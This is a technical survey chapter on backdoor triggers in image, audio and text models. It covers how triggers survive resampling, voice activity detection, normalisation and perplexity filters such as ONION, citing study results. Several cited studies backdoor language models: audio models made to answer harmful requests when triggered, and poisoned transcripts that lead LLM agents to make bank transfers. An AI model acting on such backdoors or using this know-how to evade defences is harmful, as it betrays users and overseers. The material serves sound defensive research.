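Defences that inspect a picture's frequencies usually use a Fourier transform, which turns the picture into a list of frequencies and their strengths. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes these defences as looking for abnormal changes in the strengths. One of them clusters pictures by their frequency patterns and doesn't need to know the trigger's shape or the target class.

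Li, Chen and Chen tested their own attack against a frequency-based detector, which not every attack paper does. They had tried to hide the attack well, and in a test with human inspectors it scored 52.4, against 8.3 for a visible patch, where higher means harder to spot. The poisoned images also scored well within the negligible range on a standard measure of hidden data in images. They then trained a simple linear detector on the frequency strengths of clean and poisoned images and tested it on new ones. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of poisoned images the detector catches and the share of clean images it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

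| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compression-adapted attack, coarse pattern | The same pattern | 86.9% |
| Compression-adapted attack, fine pattern | The same pattern | 71.0% |
| Compression-adapted attack, fine pattern | Its coarse pattern | 60.5% |
| Compression-adapted attack, fine pattern | FTrojan, modified to survive compression | 52.5% |

The first two rows show that an invisible trigger can still be statistically detectable. Even a linear detector does clearly better than chance on the fine pattern, which the inspectors found so hard to spot. The last two rows show that a detector trained on one pattern does much worse on another pattern from the same attack, and is close to guessing on a different attack. This limits its use to a defender, who rarely has labelled examples of the trigger that an unknown attacker chose. Better detectors than a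 linear one may transfer further, so these figures are a lower bound on what is possible.

Even at 71% accuracy, the detector's alarms are mostly false when poison is rare. In a dataset of 10,000 pictures with 500 poisoned, a detector that is right 71% of the time on both kinds would catch 355 poisoned pictures and flag 2,755 clean ones, so about eight out of nine alarms would be false.

The coarse pattern was easier to detect than the fine one but survived a second JPEG compression better, so the attacker also faces a trade-off. Abbasi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off across the field, where triggers that are harder to see tend to be more fragile, and they ask researchers to report both properties.

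FREAK was designed to detect high-frequency triggers by checking how a network's output responds to changes in an image's frequencies, but it can also miss them. On CIFAR-10, it caught 49.05% of the images with the *Checkerboard* trigger and wrongly flagged 13.86% of clean ones, a balanced accuracy of about 68%. The pattern has the highest possible frequency, but its low strength kept it from standing out much.

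Physical triggers are the reverse case, since anyone can see them but the image statistics look normal. In tests by Dao and colleagues, a frequency detector caught none of the photographs containing the trigger object, which makes sense because sunglasses in a photograph have the frequencies of a photograph. Wenger and colleagues found that four well-known defences did not work as expected against physical triggers, mainly because these defences rely on poisoned and clean pictures producing different activity inside the network. Other approaches search the trained network for the trigger object. The method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) included the right object among its top five candidates 74% of the time.

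Defenders can still detect such an attack in the training data. In Dao and colleagues' study, a defence that looks for outliers in the network's internal features removed 97.3% of the altered training images and reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to zero, but it also removed about a fifth of the clean images.

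## Audio: amplitude, sampling rate and what a microphone records

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each of which gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. The bit depth sets the range of each sample, much as it does for pixels, and the sampling rate sets the number of samples per second. The sampling rate restricts recordings more, because it excludes some sounds entirely, however loud they are.

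### Clipping and the highest frequency

In 16-bit audio, each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Suppose a recording peaks at 30,000 and the trigger adds 5,000 there. The sum is 35,000, so clipping cuts it to 32,767, and only 2,767 of the trigger's 5,000 remains.

Clipping mostly makes a trigger fainter in an image, but in a recording it also adds sound. It flattens each peak above the limit, which creates frequencies that were in neither the speech nor the trigger. People hear these as harsh distortion, so even an inaudible trigger can become noticeable if the attacker adds it to loud speech.

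The attacker can avoid clipping by turning the mixture down before saving it. Multiplying every sample by 32,767/35,000, or about 0.94, brings the peak back into range and keeps the shape of the wave. The recording becomes about 0.6 decibels quieter, which hardly anyone would notice. The attacker can also put the trigger before or after the speech, so that the two don't overlap.

A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. Speech systems usually take 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), so their highest frequency is 8 kHz. People can hear up to about 20 kHz. If software samples a 21 kHz tone at 16 kHz, sample number $n$ is

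$$\cos\!\Big(2\pi\tfrac{21000}{16000}n\Big)=\cos\!\Big(2\pi n+2\pi\tfrac{5000}{16000}n\Big)=\cos\!\Big(2\pi\tfrac{5000}{16000}n\Big).$$

The term $2\pi n$ is a whole number of turns, so it doesn't change the sample values, and the samples are exactly those of a 5 kHz tone, an effect called aliasing.

Proper resampling software prevents aliasing by applying a low-pass filter that removes everything above 8 kHz before lowering the rate. This filter removes a 21 kHz trigger, which would otherwise become a 5 kHz whistle. The whistle might still work as a trigger if the deployed system aliases the same way as the training pipeline, but anyone who plays the resampled training data can hear it.

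### Signal-to-noise ratio and what people hear

Audio papers often state the strength of a trigger as a signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, with the trigger counted as the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{trigger}}}.$$

Here $P$ is the average of the squared samples, and the SNR is in decibels (dB). A higher SNR means a weaker trigger relative to the speech. The speech has ten times the power of the trigger at 10 dB and a hundred times at 20 dB.

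SNR is a poor guide to what people hear because it ignores frequency and timing. A 21 kHz tone as powerful as the speech gives an SNR of 0 dB but is inaudible. A click in a silent pause is obvious, but the SNR can still be high because the click's power is averaged over the whole recording. SNR is especially misleading for triggers that transform the speech instead of adding to it. Flipping the sign of every sample makes no audible difference, yet the change has four times the power of the speech, which gives an SNR of −6 dB.

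A loud sound can also mask a quieter one that occurs at the same moment. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses masking in its trigger. The attack raises the pitch of each poisoned recording by five semitones and inserts a short, high tone at the loudest point. Ten people judged whether five recordings from each of several attacks sounded natural. They judged 98% of the recordings with the masked tone to be natural, and none of those from three earlier audible attacks.

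One of the three was JingleBack, a stylistic attack, whose trigger is an audio effect such as reverberation or chorus. Cai and colleagues picked the JingleBack style that worked best as an attack, and note that other styles may sound better. The test was small, with fifty judgements per attack, but it is better evidence of plausibility than any SNR.

### An ultrasonic trigger and the rate it needs

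Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used the 21 kHz tone as the trigger for an attack in *Can You Hear It?*. They worked with two versions of Speech Commands, a public dataset of one-second recordings of single words. One version had ten words (21,312 recordings) and the other had 30 (58,252). The recordings were sampled at 16 kHz, which is too low to hold the trigger, so the researchers converted them all to 44.1 kHz, the rate of a music CD, which allows frequencies up to 22.05 kHz.

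They trained three networks: a small and a large convolutional network, and a recurrent network with an attention layer. For the convolutional networks, they altered at most 80 training recordings, which was 0.59% of the ten-word training set and 0.21% of the 30-word one. Longer triggers worked better, and an inaudible trigger can run for the whole one-second recording. Splitting a short trigger into five pieces spread across the recording also helped, and could raise the attack success rate above 99% with less than 0.5% of the data poisoned. The recurrent network was harder to attack.

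The conversion to 44.1 kHz probably made the attack look easier than it would be on ordinary data. Raising the sampling rate can't restore frequencies missing from the original recording, so the clean recordings contained essentially nothing above 8 kHz, where the trigger was. This made the trigger easy for a network to learn and for a person to find. Cai and colleagues point out that the tone is plainly visible in a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies in a recording over time.

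The conversion also weakens the claim that the attacker only adds a few recordings, because everyone else's recordings must be at the high rate too. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that at sampling rates below 42 kHz, the attacker would have to modify the whole training set. They say that 16 kHz is the preferred rate for speech recognition, though public speech-to-text services accept higher rates.

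They also tested the trigger over the air. They put the small convolutional network, trained with 80 poisoned recordings, into an Android app on a phone, and played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home cinema speakers at distances of up to 1.5 metres. The backdoor worked in a silent room. The tone from the laptop triggered it reliably only when the phone was right beside the speaker. The cinema speakers kept the ASR above 80% up to one metre. When someone spoke a command at the same time, the tone was too weak to override it.

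The test shows that an attacker can make the phone register a command when nobody is speaking, but not that they can change a command someone gives. By the four levels of validity, the trigger is well-formed at 44.1 kHz but can't be represented at 16 kHz. It survives being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone in silence. It is also plausible to the ear, apart from a faint click at its start that can be audible at high volume.

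Any claim about an ultrasonic trigger must therefore include the sampling rate. Cai and colleagues used the same attack as a baseline and reported an ASR of at least 95% on every network, but they give their dataset's rate as 16 kHz and don't mention raising it. If they left it at 16 kHz, their networks cannot have been responding to a 21 kHz tone.

### Everyday sounds and voice activity detection

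An audible trigger can use the frequencies that speech systems keep, but it has to be a sound that nobody finds strange. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026, first published in 2023) used ordinary sounds from nature and daily life and reported an attack success rate near 100% with 5% of the data poisoned. The backdoor can also fire when the sound occurs by chance. They count this as extra harm, but it could equally expose the attack, as with everyday objects that accidentally set off image backdoors.

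In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) tested the idea on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, which transcribes whole sentences. They imagined a laboratory that adapts the smallest Whisper model to control a robot vehicle, using a training set from an attacker. Seven volunteers recorded 100 commands each. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm, repeated two or three times. For each poisoned recording, the attacker joined the sound to the beginning or end of the speech and added a phrase such as "shut down" to the transcript.

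With 5% of the recordings poisoned, the attack success rate averaged about 90% when the sound came before or after speech. The hydraulic lift sound on its own reached barely 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that it resembled the background noise they had mixed into the clean training data to make the model robust. If so, a defender could weaken some triggers by training on noise from the place where the system will be used.

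Joining the sound to the end of the speech avoids clipping, but because the trigger then doesn't overlap the speech, it is easy to remove with voice activity detection (VAD). VAD cuts a recording into short chunks, scores how likely each one is to contain speech and discards those below a threshold. Speech systems already use it to save computation. Bartolini and colleagues put a detector called Silero VAD in front of the poisoned model, and it almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift.

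VAD worked less well against the car horn, reducing the ASR only from about 90% to about 60% when the horn followed speech. Silero's score for a chunk depends on the chunks before it, so the high scores of a long sentence probably raise the score of a short sound right after it. Stricter settings catch more of the triggers but also cut real words. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, rose from 1% without the defence to 4% at the recommended setting and 9.5% in the worst case.

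All of these tests were digital. The recordings were well-formed and already at 16 kHz, so the sampling limit posed no problem, and forklift alarms are plausible in a factory. Bartolini and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the triggers would work in a real factory, with its echoes and distance.

### Changing the speech instead of adding to it

An attacker can keep VAD from removing the trigger by making it a property of the speech. The pitch attack by Cai and colleagues partly does this, since its trigger combines raised pitch with an inserted high tone. In their main tests, they poisoned 1% of the Speech Commands recordings and reached an ASR above 90% on four networks. A filter that removes high tones would remove the tone but not the raised pitch. When they left the tone out at test time, the ASR fell from 95.78% to 65.04% on ten words, so the pitch alone still triggered the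 backdoor in most cases.

The sampling limit affects this trigger too. Raising the pitch by five semitones increases every frequency by about a third, so at a sampling rate of 16 kHz, anything above roughly 6 kHz in the original moves past the 8 kHz limit and is lost.

Their second attack converts a recording into another person's voice without changing the words. They played triggered recordings from computer speakers to a smartphone half a metre away, at about the volume of conversation. The converted voice kept an average ASR of 80%, while the pitch trigger with its added tone fell to 53%. They attribute the drop to the phone, which may not have picked up the high tone well. If so, the phone's recording lost the added tone but kept the change to the speech itself.

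Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, compared several such triggers in audio language models, which take a spoken request and answer it. They trained three models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary recordings and to comply when the recording carried the trigger, with triggers in 5% of the training data. The ASR is then the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers. They also ran Silero VAD on the inputs. The figures are averages over the three models on their own test set:

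| Trigger | ASR without VAD | ASR with VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% |

On average, VAD almost completely stopped the noise trigger but was far less effective against the speed and emotion triggers. Results varied widely between models, though. With VAD, the speed trigger still worked every time on MiniCPM-o but only 55% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. The noise result is a little surprising, because discarding chunks should leave any noise that overlaps with speech. Perhaps the models had learned the trigger mainly from the pauses.

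Changing a recording's volume keeps the audio valid at every level, but it failed as a trigger on every model. Recordings vary in loudness all the time, so models are likely to learn to ignore it.

The accent trigger shows why an attack success rate needs a comparison with clean inputs. On AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the models answered 53.0% of requests with the accent and 45.3% of those without it, so the trigger accounts for less than eight percentage points. On Lin and colleagues' own test set, the models refused nearly all clean requests, so the 51.1% success rate there reflects a real backdoor.

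Lin and colleagues did not play any of the recordings through the air. They judged stealth by whether the training loss looked normal. This shows that someone watching the training would see little, but it does not show whether a listener would notice the changes. The changed recordings are well-formed and mostly survived VAD. They are plausible because people do speak quickly or emotionally, but this also creates a problem for the attacker, since an ordinary user in a hurry might set off the backdoor.

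A subtler change alters only the timing of the frequencies. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, passed speech through an all-pass filter, which keeps the strength of every frequency and shifts its phase, meaning the position of its peaks in time. If $\phi_x(\omega)$ is the phase of the original speech at frequency $\omega$, and $\phi_A(\omega)$ is the shift that the filter adds, the output has phase

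$$\phi_y(\omega)=\phi_x(\omega)+\phi_A(\omega).$$

The filter delays each frequency by $\tau(\omega)=-d\phi_A/d\omega$, called the group delay. Every poisoned recording gets the same delays, but no two outputs have the same phases, because the speech differs. Earlier phase attacks instead overwrote part of each recording with a fixed pattern of phases.

The attack changes only the training data. Xiong and colleagues applied the filter to some of the recordings used to train speaker-identification networks and relabelled them as the target person. Across three networks and two datasets of 251 speakers each, the attack success rate was always above 94% and averaged 97.00%. Objective measures of speech quality and content changed little. However, the filter doesn't preserve peak amplitude, because frequencies that used to cancel may now reinforce each other, so a loud recording can still clip.

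Two of the three networks use the strengths of frequencies in short slices of time, without their phases. They still respond to the trigger, probably because its delays move some sound from one slice to the next. Echoes in a room also delay frequencies by different amounts, so playback should be a hard test for this trigger. Xiong and colleagues played and re-recorded triggered speech, and report that success varied with the conditions and the network.

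### Sirens and barks played in a room

Some of the most detailed evidence on playback comes from *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026). The paper describes an attack on acoustic foundation models, which are general-purpose speech models that developers adapt to tasks such as transcription or speaker identification. It assumes that the attacker can only play a sound while someone else is talking, without knowing what the person will say or when they will start. The triggers were a siren, a dog's bark, a flute and an oboe.

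The attacker here retrains a published model and releases the altered copy, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that only change the training data. The retraining teaches the network to map recordings with the trigger at a random position to one fixed internal vector, whatever the speech, while keeping useful internal features for clean recordings. The attacker doesn't know which task the developer will choose, so the trigger has no target class and only makes the system fail.

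At an SNR of 10 dB, the siren raised the word error rate of a poisoned, adapted transcription model from 11.4% to 98.4%. It raised the rate of an unpoisoned model only from 11.4% to 14.4%. This comparison is needed because a loud enough siren would ruin any transcript, even without a backdoor. Yun and colleagues also treat the small increase in the unpoisoned model as evidence that the trigger is inconspicuous, but the increase measures how much the siren damages the speech, not whether anyone notices the siren. When the SNR was 20 dB in both training and use, which gives the siren a tenth of the power it has at 10 dB, the poisoned model's error rate was still 93.4%.

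For the test in a room, they played 204 speech samples from one loudspeaker and the trigger from another, each one metre from the microphone and on opposite sides of it. These are the word error rates:

| Input | Unpoisoned model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, digital | 11.22% | 11.46% |
| Speech, played in the room | 15.30% | 16.56% |
| Speech and trigger, digital | 13.77% | 99.88% |
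| Speech and trigger, two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% |

The backdoor clearly still works when the trigger is played over the air. But the trigger itself did more harm in the room than in the digital tests, raising the unpoisoned model's error rate by about ten points. Yun and colleagues had set the speech and the trigger to comparable perceived loudness for this test, so the siren was probably more prominent than in the digital tests at 10 dB. The experiment shows survival, the third level of validity, for one task, one room and one distance. A siren in the street is plausible, but one as loud as the speaker and only a metre away may draw attention.

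Dogs and sirens could also set off the backdoor by accident. Yun and colleagues tried a beep followed by a bark as a combined trigger. The word error rate was 81.9% with the sounds in that order, 12.5% with the order reversed, 14.9% with the bark alone and 11.9% with the beep alone. Such a combination is unlikely to occur by chance, but it is harder to use because the attacker has to play two sounds in the right order.

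### A person's own voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that fires whenever a particular person speaks, so the attacker doesn't have to play any sound. The attacker needs some recordings of that person and control over the model's fine-tuning, but no access to the deployed system.

Speech recognisers learn to transcribe words the same way whoever says them, so the attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then to give false transcripts for the target person and correct ones for everybody else. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program for their main target, the actor Judi Dench, and tested on real recordings from other sessions.

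A medium-sized Whisper model transcribed 90.2% of Naomi Watts's recordings as "I am hacked", and did the same for 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. Another recogniser, Parakeet, had a 97.0% success rate and no false alarms on the same kind of test. For four other actors, the Whisper model's success rate averaged only 50 to 68%. Similar voices can also trigger the backdoor. Of the recordings from the 16 speakers whom a voice-comparison network rated most similar to Watts, 10.9% did so.

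The false transcript can also carry an instruction. In one version, the Whisper model inserted a request for a $5,000 bank transfer into 93.2% of the target's transcripts. When Krčo and colleagues passed the altered transcripts to four language-model agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48 to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

At the time of use, this trigger meets every level of validity because the input is unaltered speech. Krčo and colleagues did not run a playback test, but their attack needed one less than the others did, because their test recordings already captured a real person through a real microphone. When they simulated poor conditions, the success rate fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise at 10 dB and to 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the sound to the telephone band, 300 to 3,400 Hz, cut it to 53.2%, but the three training runs differed so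 much (a standard deviation of 49 points) that the average is unreliable.

### Which processing steps stop which triggers

The figures in the table below come from the experiments above. The other entries follow from how each step works and are not test results.

| Trigger | Resampling to 16 kHz, or a low-pass filter | Voice activity detection | Lossy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Removes it | Cuts it only where nobody speaks | Probably removes it |
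| Everyday sound before or after speech | Leaves it mostly intact | Removes most; a car horn after speech kept about 60% | Probably leaves it |
| Everyday sound over speech | Leaves it mostly intact | Background noise fell from 88.7% to 1.3%; short sounds over words should remain | Probably leaves it |
| Raised pitch with a masked tone | Can remove the tone; pitch alone kept about 65% | Little to cut | May remove the tone |
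| Speed or emotion | Leaves it mostly intact | 100% fell to 83.3% and 76.3% | Probably leaves it |
| Shifted phases | Uncertain | Nothing to cut | Uncertain |
| The speaker's own voice | Telephone band cut it from 90.2% to 53.2% | Nothing to cut | Probably leaves it |

Resampling to 16 kHz with a proper low-pass filter removes the ultrasonic trigger and loses little, because 16 kHz is the usual rate for speech. The filter must be applied before the rate is lowered, or the tone will reappear at 5 kHz. Voice activity detection is the next easiest step. It works best against triggers that are separate from the speech, but it doesn't stop all of them. Bartolini and colleagues mention an attack that adds stretches of silence, which two voice activity detectors failed to stop, though they suspect the attack's designers hadn't tuned the detectors.

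There is much less evidence on how compression affects triggers in audio than in images. Xiong and colleagues list compression, filtering, resampling and coarser rounding as steps that can disrupt an audio trigger and may also harm the recognition of clean speech. Lossy formats such as MP3 save space largely by discarding what listeners can't hear. They are therefore most likely to damage an inaudible or masked trigger, much as JPEG damages fine pixel patterns, and least likely to damage a siren or a voice.

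Triggers that change the speed, emotion, pitch, timbre or phase of speech add nothing foreign to filter out, and neither does a trigger that is a person's own voice. To remove such a trigger from the input, a defender has to change the speech itself. Krčo and colleagues tried this with two programs that disguise the speaker's voice. On the medium-sized Whisper model, with two actors as targets, the disguises cut the attack's success rate to between 0 and 7.3%. The rate rose again to between 52.6 and 99.1% when the attacker included disguised recordings in the fine-tuning data.

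Retraining the model on clean speech worked better against that attack. The Whisper backdoor then succeeded at most 2.3% of the time, even when the clean data didn't include the target person. Retraining was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, where one set of clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The siren backdoor also weakened with enough retraining, but Yun and colleagues needed at least 80 hours of transcribed speech to bring the word error rate below 20%.

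## Text: vocabulary, tokenisation and natural wording

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level or make a recording slightly louder without anyone noticing, but text has no equivalent of these small changes. A language model reads tokens from a fixed list, called its vocabulary, and each position in a text holds exactly one token. The smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a character, and a reader can usually see it.

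Any string of characters counts as text, including nonsense, so nearly every text trigger is representable and well-formed. Source code and other text that a program has to parse are exceptions. The attacker's main difficulties are making sure the trigger survives processing and making it look ordinary.

### Why small shifts disappear

As described earlier, an attacker who shifts a token's vector has to project the result onto the nearest token to get text again. Suppose the original token has the vector $e_a$, another token has the vector $e_b$, and the shift is $\delta$. The projection prefers the second token only if $\lVert e_a+\delta-e_b\rVert<\lVert\delta\rVert$. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives

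$$\delta\cdot(e_b-e_a)>\tfrac12\lVert e_b-e_a\rVert^2 .$$

The shift must therefore move the vector past the midpoint between the two tokens. A shift shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token has no effect.

For example, if "good" is at (2, 1) and "great" is at (2.6, 1.8), the distance between them is 1. A shift of 0.4 from "good" towards "great" projects back to "good". A shift of 0.6 projects to "great", so the actual change is 1.0 instead of 0.6. This resembles rounding pixel values, but the steps are large and uneven. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a helpful shift rarely points straight at another token. The nearest token may even have the opposite meaning, since opposites often have similar vectors. The same gaps between tokens affect trigger inversion, which searches a trained model for a trigger.

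A backdoor attacker can avoid most of these problems by starting from a real phrase, but must still make sure the model receives matching tokens in training and in use.

### From tokens to text and back

Most attackers can supply only text, which the victim's tokeniser then splits into tokens. Many tokenisers start from single characters and merge pairs in a fixed order. Suppose the rules merge "s" and "u" into "su", then "d" and "o" into "do", then "su" and "do" into "sudo". An attacker's search might find that the three tokens "su", "d", "o" make a good trigger. Written as text, they become "sudo", which the tokeniser turns into a single token, so the model never receives the three tokens the attacker chose.

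Let $D$ decode tokens to text and $E$ encode text as tokens. A token sequence $t$ can reach the model through text only if

$$E(D(t))=t .$$

An attacker who controls training can ignore this condition during training, but a data-only attacker can't.

The surrounding text can also change how a trigger is tokenised. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word at the start of a line can have a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Punctuation next to a trigger can merge with its first or last characters. An attacker can place the trigger in varied contexts in the training data so that the model learns several tokenisations of it.

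Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and gibberish made by decoding 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents should average fewer than 800 tokens, but the reported average was 1,680. The tokeniser used in training probably split the gibberish into more tokens than the researchers had used to make it. This did not harm the attack, because any unpredictable text would have worked.

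### Normalisation, spell-checking and length limits

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can encode the same visible text in several ways. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalisation replaces such variants with a single form. NFC normalisation unifies only encodings like these, while the stronger NFKC also replaces variants such as extra-wide letters with ordinary ones.

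*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the victim's tokeniser, and uses a row of ten half-width full stops from East Asian typography as the trigger. NFKC turns each of these into the full-width version. The backdoor can still work if NFKC is applied in both training and use, because the model learns the converted row. If it is applied only in use, the characters the model learned to respond to no longer reach it.

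Normalisation doesn't remove every look-alike or invisible character. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but neither NFC nor NFKC merges them because they are different letters. A pipeline needs a separate table of look-alike characters to merge them. Both forms also leave zero-width characters in place.

A spell-checker is likely to remove rare strings and words with look-alike letters, because neither appears in its dictionary. It doesn't change a correctly spelled sentence, even if it is a trigger. It also damages names, technical terms and code, which limits where a defender can use it.

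Length limits can remove a trigger that comes too late in the text. If a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, a trigger at the end of a 600-token review is cut off. A trigger can also displace other text. Adding a 20-token sentence to the start of a 500-token text pushes the last eight tokens over the limit, and those may matter to the task. In training, a pipeline may split long documents, which can separate the trigger from the behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn. Measuring ASR only on short texts misses these losses.

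### Words, sentences, styles and topics as triggers

A rare string has the fewest false activations because ordinary users never type it. When Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned models the same tasks without the trigger, a row of full stops, the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. However, the attacker has to get the string into the model's input, and anyone who sees it may wonder why it is there.

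A fixed sentence looks more natural but is less precise. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, compared sentences with topics. LoRA adapters are small add-on files that adapt a language model to a task, and people share them online. The researchers trained poisoned adapters themselves, so their results are weak evidence about data-only attacks. They also measured the *false trigger rate*, which is how often the attacker's output appears when the full trigger is absent:

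| Adapter's task | Trigger | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe | A polite sentence introducing the reply | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| Masking personal data | A sentence in capitals asking to see the masked items | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| General chat | The topic "Joe Biden" | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Medical advice | The topic "basketball player" | 67.1% | 33.8% |

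An unpoisoned safety judge already scored 4.7% on the false-trigger test, so the backdoor added only about two points to the judge's score. The other three unpoisoned adapters scored zero. The topic triggers did worse than the sentence trigger. Their test was arguably easier because it replaced the topic with unrelated content, while the sentence test included incomplete versions of the sentence.

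Topics are imprecise triggers because they have no sharp boundary. A model that learns to be negative about one politician may be negative about others too. The attacker can make the backdoor stronger by accepting more false triggers. A stronger version of the Biden backdoor reached an ASR of 93.9%, but its false trigger rate was 74.9%.

Requiring several ordinary words together makes a trigger more precise. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used one to five words from a particular field, which could appear anywhere in the query. These are the false activation rates on 5,000 general queries:

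| Words in the trigger | Qwen-7B | Mistral-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four or five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the second word. But general queries seldom mention the trigger's field, so the rates would probably be higher among people who work in that field and use those words every day.

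A trigger can also be a grammatical pattern (a structural trigger) or a writing style (a style trigger). The attacker might rewrite each poisoned text to open with a clause that begins with "when", or rewrite it as poetry or in the style of the Bible. No single word reveals the trigger, but rewriting can change the meaning or produce stiff prose, and ordinary users sometimes write in the same way.

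The table below compares these triggers on only the two higher levels, because all of them are representable and well-formed. Apart from the figures above, the entries follow from how the triggers work.

| Trigger | Survives processing | Looks ordinary | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word or string | Unless spell-checking or normalisation changes it | No | Has to get it into the input; almost no false activations |
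| Look-alike characters | Unless the pipeline converts them | To a reader, but not to a program that lists the characters | The same |
| Fixed sentence | Unless a length limit cuts it off | If it suits the context | Partial copies can set it off |
| Sentence structure | Unless someone paraphrases the text | Often stiff | Ordinary writing can match it |
| Style | Unless someone paraphrases the text | Only where the style is expected | Rewriting can change the meaning |
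| Topic | Nearly always | Yes | False activations in about a third of tests |

### Perplexity and ONION

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token $x_t$ the probability $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ after reading the tokens before it, a text of $T$ tokens has perplexity

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4.

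ONION, a defence from 2020, removes one word at a time and measures how the text's perplexity changes. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ the perplexity without word $i$, that word's score is $s_i=p_0-p_i$. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold $t$.

Suppose an attacker inserts a rare word with a probability of 1/4,096 into the four-word text, and the other probabilities stay the same. The five probabilities multiply to 1/1,048,576, which gives a perplexity of 16. Removing the rare word brings the perplexity back to 4, so that word scores 12. Removing one of the ordinary words with a probability of 1/4 raises the perplexity to 22.6, so that word scores −6.6. With a threshold of 0, ONION deletes the rare word and keeps the ordinary one.

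Suppose the attacker instead adds a fluent five-word phrase in which each word has a probability of 1/4. The perplexity stays at 4. Deleting one word breaks the phrase, so the next word's probability might fall from 1/4 to 1/64. The perplexity then rises to about 5.7, giving the deleted word a score of −1.7. ONION keeps that word unless the threshold is negative, but with a negative threshold it also deletes ordinary words that the text doesn't need.

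Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, tested ONION against phrases of this kind. They trained robot controllers to fail in a chosen way when a command began with a phrase such as "Based on the task description," or "From the robot's perspective,". They had generated candidate phrases with a language model and kept those with the lowest perplexity, so the triggers were well suited to passing this test. The test used 148 triggered commands and 37 clean ones:

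| Threshold | Triggered commands that lost at least one trigger token | Clean commands altered |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 56.8% | 94.6% |
| −1 | 16.2% | 86.5% |
| 0 (default) | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 48.6% |

The 56.8% is not a detection rate in the usual sense, because at that threshold ONION deletes words from nearly every command, and some of them happen to belong to the trigger. It never removed a whole trigger. The rate also varied widely between phrases. Two of the four lost a token in 36 of 37 commands, while the phrase about the robot's perspective never lost one. On one set of tasks, adding that phrase lowered the average perplexity from 42.1 to 38.2.

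The test data may partly explain the damage to clean commands, since ONION altered almost half of these commands even at the highest threshold. Chen, Sun and colleagues also found that ONION missed most triggers, but in their tests it passed every clean text. It caught only 5.3% and 3.4% of the texts with trigger sentences, and none of those with trigger topics.

Fluent triggers are less precise. When Liu and colleagues replaced one word in each trigger phrase with a synonym, such as "job" for "task", the attack success rate fell by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. This helps the attacker because the trigger can survive some editing, but a similar phrase could set off the backdoor by accident.

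Scoring the whole text avoids ONION's word-by-word weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, flagged a text if its perplexity was far above the average for clean texts. They tried this on a chat dataset and two sets of short questions, with backdoors in a Llama model:

| Trigger | SIQA: caught / false alarms | UltraChat: caught / false alarms | CommonsenseQA: caught / false alarms |
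|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.2% / 97.5% | 52.3% / 35.1% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Sentence structure | 94.0% / 43.7% | 62.8% / 4.3% | 96.5% / 13.9% |
| Biblical style | 86.2% / 46.5% | 42.6% / 17.0% | 82.1% / 96.8% |
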